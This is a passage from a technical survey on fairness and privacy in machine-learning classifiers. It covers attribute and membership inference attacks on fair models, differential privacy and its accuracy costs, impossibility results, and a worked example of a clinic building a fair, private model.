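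In the later study, the same three researchers found that fairness training reliably protected the attribute. They trained small neural networks on the census, COMPAS and MEPS data, and on 8,212 face photographs to predict whether the person was over 35. When an attacker saw only the decisions of ordinary networks, the balanced accuracy of inferring the attribute ranged from 0.53 (race on MEPS) to 0.78 (sex on the photographs). Enforcing demographic parity with the reductions approach lowered it to about 0.5, in line with the formula. Adversarial debiasing also brought the balanced accuracy of attacks on scores close to 0.5. The protection held when the researchers trained a model on census data from Alabama and gave the attacker data from other states.

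The two studies' results may differ because of the fairness constraint. *DIKAIOS* describes its constraint for the reductions approach as equal prediction rates within each true label. This is equalised odds, which the later study proves leaves some leakage whenever base rates differ. The constraint would not explain the varying results for adversarial debiasing.

Aalmoes and colleagues conclude that enforcing fairness also protects attribute privacy, with no loss of accuracy beyond what fairness itself causes. In their tests, demographic parity lowered accuracy by 15% on the census data and 5% on MEPS. The ordinary census network in *DIKAIOS* was 83% accurate, so the fair one was probably about 70% accurate. Predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000 is right about 76% of the time on the full census data, satisfies demographic parity exactly and reveals nothing about anyone. The experiment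 supports the formula, but a fair model that is less accurate than a constant prediction is weak evidence that attribute privacy is possible with a reasonable loss of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues lost far less accuracy on the same kind of data, so a better-tuned version might be both private and accurate.

### Internal features and the model's older version

Classifiers often compute an internal summary of each case, called its features, before producing an output, and an organisation may store these features or share them with partners. In their 2025 experiments with face photographs, Tian and colleagues tried to infer gender from the outputs and from the features in the layer just before the final classification. They also combined the results of the ordinary network and its fairer replacement.

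| Data and information available | Ordinary network | Fair network | Both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, outputs | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| CelebA, internal features | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |
| UTKFace, outputs | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| UTKFace, internal features | 84.5% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| FairFace, outputs | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% |
| FairFace, internal features | 68.3% | 67.8% | 73.6% |

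Fairness training made gender harder to infer from the model's outputs, but the features kept almost all of the information about gender. The drop on CelebA from 83.4% to 82.9% is too small to count as protection, since a second set of runs in the same setting gave 86.1% and 85.2%. A network can learn to ignore gender in its final step without removing it from the features.

(Anyone who has a face photograph can usually guess the person's gender without attacking a model. The realistic attacker here is someone who has the stored scores or features but not the pictures.)

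Access to both networks' outputs raised accuracy in inferring the protected attribute on CelebA by 18.7 points over access to the ordinary network alone. In the membership tests, it added only 0.8 points. The difference makes sense because fairness training moves the groups' scores in different directions, so the change in a person's score helps reveal their group.

The leak is clearest with reweighing. In the earlier logistic regression with sex as an input, reweighing multiplies every woman's odds of acceptance by 2.25 and every man's by 0.375. An outsider who saw a stored application's scores before and after reweighing would know the applicant's sex with certainty, because women's scores rise and men's fall. If sex is not an input, the change in score is weaker evidence of the applicant's sex.

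### Using the fairness constraint as a clue

Knowing that a model is fair can also help an attacker. Ferry and colleagues tried to recover the protected attribute of everyone in a training set. Their two-step attack assumes that the attacker knows the rest of each record, the model's predictions and the fairness constraint, and has data on a separate set of similar people, including their protected attribute.

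1. Train a model on the separate set to guess each person's group, with a confidence for each guess.
2. Change as few guesses as possible, starting with the least confident, until the guessed groups satisfy the constraint.

Suppose a model satisfies demographic parity exactly and gives positive predictions to 50 of 100 training examples. In the first step, the attacker guesses that 50 are women, 15 of them with positive predictions, and 50 are men, 35 of them with positive predictions. These guesses cannot all be right, because parity requires half of each group to have positive predictions. The attacker has to change at least 20 guesses, by moving "men" with positive predictions to the women's group or "women" with negative predictions to the men's. If 14 of the 20 changes are correct, the attacker ends up with eight more correct guesses.

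Ferry and colleagues ran the attack 100 times per setting on three US census data sets, against decision trees of depth 8. The second step always improved the reconstruction, and the improvement grew as the fairness tolerance shrank. The largest gain with the reductions approach was 0.06, for demographic parity by race in a training set of about 45,300 people in Texas. Equal opportunity helped the attacker least, because it constrains predictions only for people with a positive label, who are a minority in these data sets.

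Aalmoes and colleagues object that real attackers rarely know how a developer trained a model. Ferry and colleagues had tested a version of the attack in which the attacker measures several fairness gaps on the separate set and assumes that the constraint applies to the smallest one. Against a post-processed model on the Texas data, this raised the attack's accuracy from 0.690 to 0.743, compared with 0.756 for an attacker who knew the constraint.

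Part of the gain probably comes from a weak first guess. The guessing model used a loss that gives up some plain accuracy to identify more members of the smaller group, but the reported score is plain accuracy. An attacker who knew each person's exact chance of belonging to each group would learn almost nothing more from a fact about the totals of 45,300 people. The result therefore shows that a fairness constraint can improve the guesses of an imperfect attacker, and real attackers are imperfect. It doesn't contradict the proof that an attacker who has only a single decision from a model with demographic parity learns nothing about the person's group.

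### Unequal exposure

As with membership, an average can hide a few badly exposed groups. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, studied models that take the secret attribute as an input. The attacker knows a person's other features and true label, queries the model once for each possible value of the secret attribute, and picks the value whose prediction best fits that label. The attack works better in groups where the secret attribute and the label are strongly correlated.

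The attacker can also find the groups with a strong correlation without knowing anyone's secret. If changing only the secret value shifts the model's confidence a lot, the correlation is probably strong. On the Adult census data, the attack was right about 70.0% of all people and 86.7% of the most exposed tenth, which the attacker identified by occupation, type of work, race and sex. On Texas hospital records, where the researchers had set the correlations, accuracy was 61.0% overall and 100% for the most exposed 1%.

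An attacker could achieve some of this accuracy without the model, by guessing the protected attribute from general patterns in similar data. On Adult, such an attacker guessed correctly for 77.9% of the most exposed tenth of records when the similar data matched the training data perfectly, and for 68.7% when it did not. The model's leakage is therefore better measured by how far an attack's accuracy exceeds these figures than by the accuracy itself.

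Kabir and colleagues used the reductions approach with equalised odds on data in which the attack worked better on one sex than on the other. The model stayed fair, but much of the difference in the attack's success remained. Equalised odds limits differences in error rates, whereas this attack depends on how strongly the secret attribute and the label are correlated within each group. Reweighing by the secret attribute removes that correlation from the weighted data as a whole, so it should weaken the attack on average, but strong correlations could remain within an occupation or a hospital ward.

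## Reducing the leakage of a fair classifier

Ordinary methods of limiting overfitting reduce leakage with the least loss of usefulness. Restricting the model's outputs makes it less useful, because this withholds information from users as well as attackers. Differential privacy usually reduces usefulness the most, because it makes the model less accurate.

### Simpler models, looser tolerances and more data

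In Chang and Shokri's tests on law students, tree depth affected privacy risk more than the fairness constraint did, so the first step is to limit the model's complexity. A minimum leaf size limits a tree most directly. If every leaf holds at least 50 people, removing one of them changes that leaf's prediction by at most two percentage points, although it may also change the splits above. Example weights weaken this protection. Someone with a weight of 4 in a leaf with 49 people of weight 1 contributes 7.5% of the prediction, so a developer who uses reweighing should also cap the largest weight.

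Loosening a very tight fairness tolerance has little effect on fairness. In six experiments by Chang and Shokri, the fairness gap on test data differed by at most 0.008 between tolerances of 0.001 and 0.01. Loosening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.1 can widen the gap considerably. On COMPAS, grouped by race, the test gap rose from 0.073 to 0.131.

Collecting more data from the small cell helps everyone in it. By the influence argument, going from 50 records to 200 cuts one person's effect on the model by about three quarters. The extra records make the cell look four times as common as it is, but the developer can correct this by giving each record a weight of one quarter. The drawback is that 200 people now carry a small risk, instead of 50 people carrying a larger one.

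Suleymanov and colleagues added artificial records to balance outcomes across groups. Privacy risk fell on the bank and COMPAS data but not consistently elsewhere, and some groups became more exposed when the model was a neural network. Artificial records that closely resemble the real ones add little independent information, so a group-outcome cell with few real records remains effectively small.

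### Restricting the outputs

Tian and colleagues argue for three restrictions on what outsiders can see, but do not measure their effects. A fourth restriction suits the randomised classifiers that the reductions approach produces.

| Restriction | What it withholds | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Return only the predicted label | The model's confidence | Doctors cannot see how certain a diagnosis is, and lenders cannot rank applicants by risk |
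| Round the scores | Small differences between people | Rankings contain ties, and some uses need more precision |
| Give access to one version only | Changes in a person's score after fairness training | Outsiders cannot compare the versions for themselves |
| Draw one classifier per person and keep it | The average over many draws | Nobody can get a different answer by asking again |

Returning only labels reduces the leakage but does not eliminate it. For white law students who failed, the privacy risk of the fair trees is 0.71 when an attacker sees only the trees' decisions, compared with 0.82 when the attacker sees the losses.

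Rounding a classifier's confidence scores mostly protects people whose presence in the training data was already hard to detect. In the earlier LiRA example, the typical confidence in one person's label was 0.50 without that person in the training data and 0.88 with them. Rounded to one decimal place, these become 0.5 and 0.9, which are just as easy to tell apart. The confidence in the second person's label, 0.85 or 0.87, rounds to 0.9 either way, but those values were already close.

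Tian and colleagues warn that keeping versions apart may be impractical, because organisations preserve old models for audits. An archived model does no harm if outsiders cannot query it. An old model that was already public is harder to deal with, since people may have saved its predictions. A developer who trains for fairness before the first release avoids this problem.

Restrictions on outputs do nothing once someone obtains the model itself, for example a business partner who runs it on their own computers.

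### The differential privacy bound

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person's record from the model, whatever attack they use. A training algorithm M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Let D include a particular person and D′ leave them out, and let S be all the models that would make an attacker guess "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false positive rate (FPR):

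TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can find at most about 0.27% of members. δ adds almost nothing to this limit because developers usually set it very low, at 0.00001 for example. Swapping D and D′ gives a second inequality, and together the two inequalities limit the privacy risk to at most (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% false positive rate | Highest possible privacy risk |
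|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.52 |
| 0.85 | 0.23% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.95 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

Chang and Shokri give a simpler cap, (e^ε + δ)/2, which says nothing once ε exceeds 0.69.

The bound is the same for every cell, however small. It is a worst case, and the attacks in published tests do much less well than it allows. At ε = 8 the guarantee permits an almost perfect attack, so a low measured risk is evidence about the attacks tried rather than about the guarantee.

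The ε values of models trained on the same people add up, so two models with ε = 1 have a joint ε of at most 2. An ordinary model generally has no finite ε, so a private fair model cannot protect people whose scores from the ordinary model it replaced are already public.

### Training with clipped, noisy gradients

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

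1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss separately.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C, so that no single person can move the model further than that.
4. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and update the parameters.
5. Keep a running total of the privacy spent, and stop before it exceeds the chosen ε and δ.

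Reweighing is hard to combine with this procedure. The smallest cell in the synthetic data has a weight of 4.2, which turns a gradient of length 1 into one of length 4.2. If C is 1, clipping shortens it back to 1 and the weight has no effect. Multiplying by the weight after clipping preserves its effect, but one person can then move the model 4.2 times as far, so training on everyone's data needs 4.2 times as much noise.

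The weights also come from counts of the training data, so a strict privacy guarantee requires adding noise to the counts. Noise at ε = 0.1 typically shifts each count by about 10 people, which changes a count of 1,000 by 1% and a count of 50 by 20%.

The reductions approach loses some privacy in every round. If each of 50 rounds trains a model with ε = 1, adding these up gives a total ε of 50, which guarantees almost no privacy. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with the number of rounds.

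### Tests of the defence

Tian and colleagues trained their smile classifier with DP-SGD at ε = 0.85 and repeated the attacks on membership and gender. The table gives attack accuracies.

| Attack | Without DP-SGD | With DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, fair network only | 53.2% | 50.8% |
| Membership, old and fair networks | 60.6% | 53.4% |
| Gender from internal features, fair network only | 82.9% | 64.3% |
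| Gender from internal features, both networks | 87.6% | 67.1% |

They probably trained the old network with DP-SGD too, since an attack on the undefended old network alone had reached 59.8%. LiRA found 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. Differential privacy does not guarantee the drop in gender inference, which may have happened simply because the noisy networks learned less about faces in general. The classifiers also became less accurate as ε fell.

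Suleymanov and colleagues combined differential privacy with each fairness method on tabular data. Their private random forests brought the measured risk of nearly every cell to between 0.48 and 0.52 on the bank, COMPAS and medical spending data, whichever fairness method they used. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for each cell of the bank data in the LiRA experiment.

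| Bank customers | No fairness method | Reweighing | Reductions approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, did not sign up | +4.1 | +2.9 | −9.4 |
| 25 or older, did not sign up | +1.6 | +1.8 | −14.3 |
| Under 25, signed up | −39.7 | −33.7 | −26.9 |
| 25 or older, signed up | −35.0 | −35.3 | −23.4 |

In a second run with a threshold attack, the private forests predicted that almost no customers would sign up. With every fairness method, they identified fewer than 5% of those who did. Overall accuracy barely reflects this failure because about 87% of customers did not sign up. Suleymanov and colleagues note that most fairness measures improved under differential privacy only because the groups' accuracies fell together.

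On the law school data, making the neural networks private at ε = 8 changed no cell's accuracy. But accuracy on students who failed was below 5% with or without the noise, because both versions predicted that nearly everyone would pass, so the noise could hardly lower it.

They also report that the smallest COMPAS cell lost both accuracy and protection at ε = 3 and ε = 5. Its risk fell inside the 0.48 to 0.52 band in only one of five settings at ε = 3 and in none at ε = 5. Small-sample bias could explain this. If each of the attack's three data splits holds a third of the records, the cell has about 320 members. With that few members, a search for the best threshold scores about 0.524 even when nothing leaks.

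For developers who put privacy first, the study recommends combining differential privacy with a simple model and reweighing, and monitoring the accuracy of each cell. The forest results support the warning about accuracy more clearly than they support the preference for reweighing, because on the bank data reweighing lost about as much as using no fairness method.

### Who loses accuracy

The common objection to DP-SGD is that it reduces accuracy more for small groups. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed this in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). DP-SGD reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones, and more on tweets in African-American English than on other tweets. Classes that the model trained without DP-SGD predicted badly tended to lose the most accuracy.

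A rough calculation shows why the noise affects small cells more. Suppose batches contain 64 people, the clipping threshold C is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A cell with 40% of the data supplies about 26 people per batch, and their combined gradient can be up to 26 times the noise. A cell with 2% supplies about 1.3 people, whose combined gradient is barely larger than the noise at most. Clipping adds to the disadvantage, because badly fitted examples have longer gradients and lose more of their length. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives much the same causes mathematically: data imbalance, clipping and differences in the size of the features that identify each group.

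Small groups do not always lose the most accuracy under differentially private training. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one test in which accuracy fell by 7 points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on an underrepresented one. On two census data sets, however, the minority did not consistently lose more accuracy. In one comparison, men lost more than women, even though the non-private model was less accurate for women. The paper suggests that the difficulty of each group's data and the type of model matter as well as group size.

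Researchers have tried several remedies, each with its own cost:

- Sampling small groups more often. In *What You See is What You Get* (2022), this narrowed the accuracy differences between groups at the same ε, but it lowered test accuracy on celebrity photographs by about 8 points.
- Separate clipping limits for each group. The same paper found that this kept more overall accuracy than sampling but left larger differences between groups.
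- Training many "teacher" models on separate slices of the data and releasing only a model that learns from their noisy votes, a method called PATE. The survey *SoK* (2023) relays a finding that this harms small groups less than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels, with a best number of teachers somewhere in the middle. With too many teachers, a cell of 50 people is spread so thinly that few teachers learn anything about it.

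Even with noise, some groups remain more exposed than others. Yang and colleagues found that DP-SGD narrowed the difference in attack advantage between the most and least exposed digits from 4.92 to 3.54 percentage points. Attacks with shared thresholds, which take less computation, instead showed the difference growing slightly. The digits whose examples had larger gradients were more exposed, so Yang and colleagues also set a separate clipping limit for each group to even out privacy. This can conflict with evening out accuracy, because a tighter limit protects a hard-to-learn group but also makes it harder to learn.

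### When privacy rules out fairness

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, argued that differential privacy can make exact equality of error rates impossible. Sushant Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof and proved a stronger result. (He is not the Agarwal behind the reductions approach.) An algorithm can output only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same answer, if it meets all of these conditions:

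- It satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, for any finite ε.
- Every classifier it could possibly output is fair, at least approximately.
- This holds for every population it might receive, without restriction.

When δ = 0, changing one record can shrink the probability of an output but never to zero. A series of small changes can turn any population into any other, so a classifier that is possible for one population is possible for all, and must therefore be fair for all. But a classifier that rejects some woman and accepts some man is very unfair for a population in which nearly all the women resemble her and would repay, while nearly all the men resemble him and would default. Only constant classifiers are fair for every population.

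The result matters little in practice, because an unfair classifier can be extremely unlikely. With ε = 1, changing 1,000 records one at a time can reduce its probability to about 1 in 10^434. Cummings and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that is private and, with high probability, approximately fair. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) adds that both impossibility proofs rely on specially constructed data.

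Even without a privacy requirement, exact fairness can limit a classifier to the accuracy of a constant one. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, give an example in which accepting everyone is right 65% of the time. Rejecting one type of applicant, who repays 45% of the time, raises accuracy to 68.75%. But that type exists in only one group, and to restore equal opportunity the classifier would have to reject applicants from the other group who mostly repay. No classifier that satisfies equal opportunity beats 65%. This can happen only when the features don't fully determine the label, as is usual with data about people.

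### Private versions of the reductions approach

*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) describes a company that wants a fair model but may not know its customers' race, which a regulator holds. The two could use encrypted computation to train a model together without the company seeing the race data, but the finished model could still reveal it. For example, a support vector machine stores some of its training records, including race if race is an input.

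Their guarantee covers only the protected attribute. Two training sets count as neighbours if they differ only in one person's protected attribute. The model then reveals little about anyone's race beyond what general patterns, such as the link between postcode and race, already suggest. The guarantee does not address membership inference, so the model may still reveal who was in the data.

Their simpler algorithm is a private version of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. It trains a classifier without the attribute, adds noise to the share of people in each combination of group, label and prediction, and computes the fairness adjustment from the noisy shares. The other is a private version of the reductions approach. It adds noise to the measured fairness violations in every round and trains each classifier with a private learner.

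In the paper's formulas, both depend on the smallest cell. This table assumes two groups and ε = 1. The middle column is a worst-case bound with 95% confidence, and the last column assumes 50 rounds and δ = 0.00001. A true violation lies between −1 and 1.

| People in the smallest cell | Extra fairness gap from private post-processing | Noise scale per round in the private reductions approach |
|---|---|---|
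| 50 | No useful limit | 7.8 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 3.9 |
| 430 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

Averaging over 50 rounds reduces the noise about sevenfold, which is still far too little for a cell of 50. Running more rounds doesn't solve this, because each round then needs more noise. By contrast, extra computation in the ordinary reductions approach brings the result closer to the best fair classifier.

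Post-processing must use the protected attribute when making decisions. Jagielski and colleagues show that using it also allows a better trade-off between privacy, fairness and accuracy in the reductions approach, though only for equal false positive rates. Chang and Shokri say that the accuracy of these private fair models drops significantly.

*Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) says these algorithms don't contradict the impossibility result because they allow δ above 0. The private reductions approach does, but the post-processing algorithm has δ = 0. It is consistent with the result because it is fair only with high probability.

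*The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) gives a different private algorithm that needs fewer records in theory, exponentially fewer in some settings. It also protects mainly the sensitive attribute, but it protects the other features too if the set of possible models is finite or the loss is convex, as it is for logistic regression. The work is theoretical, so it does not show how much accuracy a classifier would lose on real data.

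*Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (2024) derives the smallest change in predictions needed for demographic parity. It then gives a differentially private algorithm with guarantees for accuracy and fairness.

### A clinic with 120 women who dropped out

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will finish treatment for addiction. It has 10,000 records, and 120 of them belong to women who dropped out. Membership in the data is sensitive because it reveals that someone was treated for addiction. The clinic trains on half of the records, with 60 of these women as members and 60 as non-members.

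1. Train an ordinary model with a minimum leaf size of 50 and audit the cell. A search for the best threshold will score about 0.55 even if nothing leaks, and a threshold fixed in advance has a margin of ±0.09. A measured risk of 0.60 is therefore weak evidence of a leak, and the clinic should repeat the test with several random splits.
2. If the clinic may use a patient's sex in its decisions, adjust the finished model's outputs first, and keep its original scores private. Otherwise, use reweighing for demographic parity or the reductions approach for equalised odds. One of the 60 women changes the cell's rate by 0.017, so a tolerance below 0.02 makes little sense.
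3. Compare the fairness gap on the training data with the gap on the held-out data. If only the training gap closed, the model fitted the 60 women without learning anything useful about others like them. Loosen the constraint or drop it.
4. Show staff a yes-or-no answer or a broad risk band, keep each patient's random draw fixed, and withdraw any earlier version on the same day.
5. If the model will leave the clinic, or the audit still finds a clear leak, train with differential privacy at an ε of about 1. A batch of 64 will contain fewer than one of these women on average, so the clinic should check whether the private model ever predicts that a woman will drop out.
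6. If it never does, the clinic needs more data. Even the private post-processing bound requires about 430 women who dropped out in the training set to hold the extra fairness gap to 0.10, seven times as many as the clinic has. It could pool records with other clinics. Failing that, staff would have to assess all the women without the model, because nobody knows in advance which of them will drop out.
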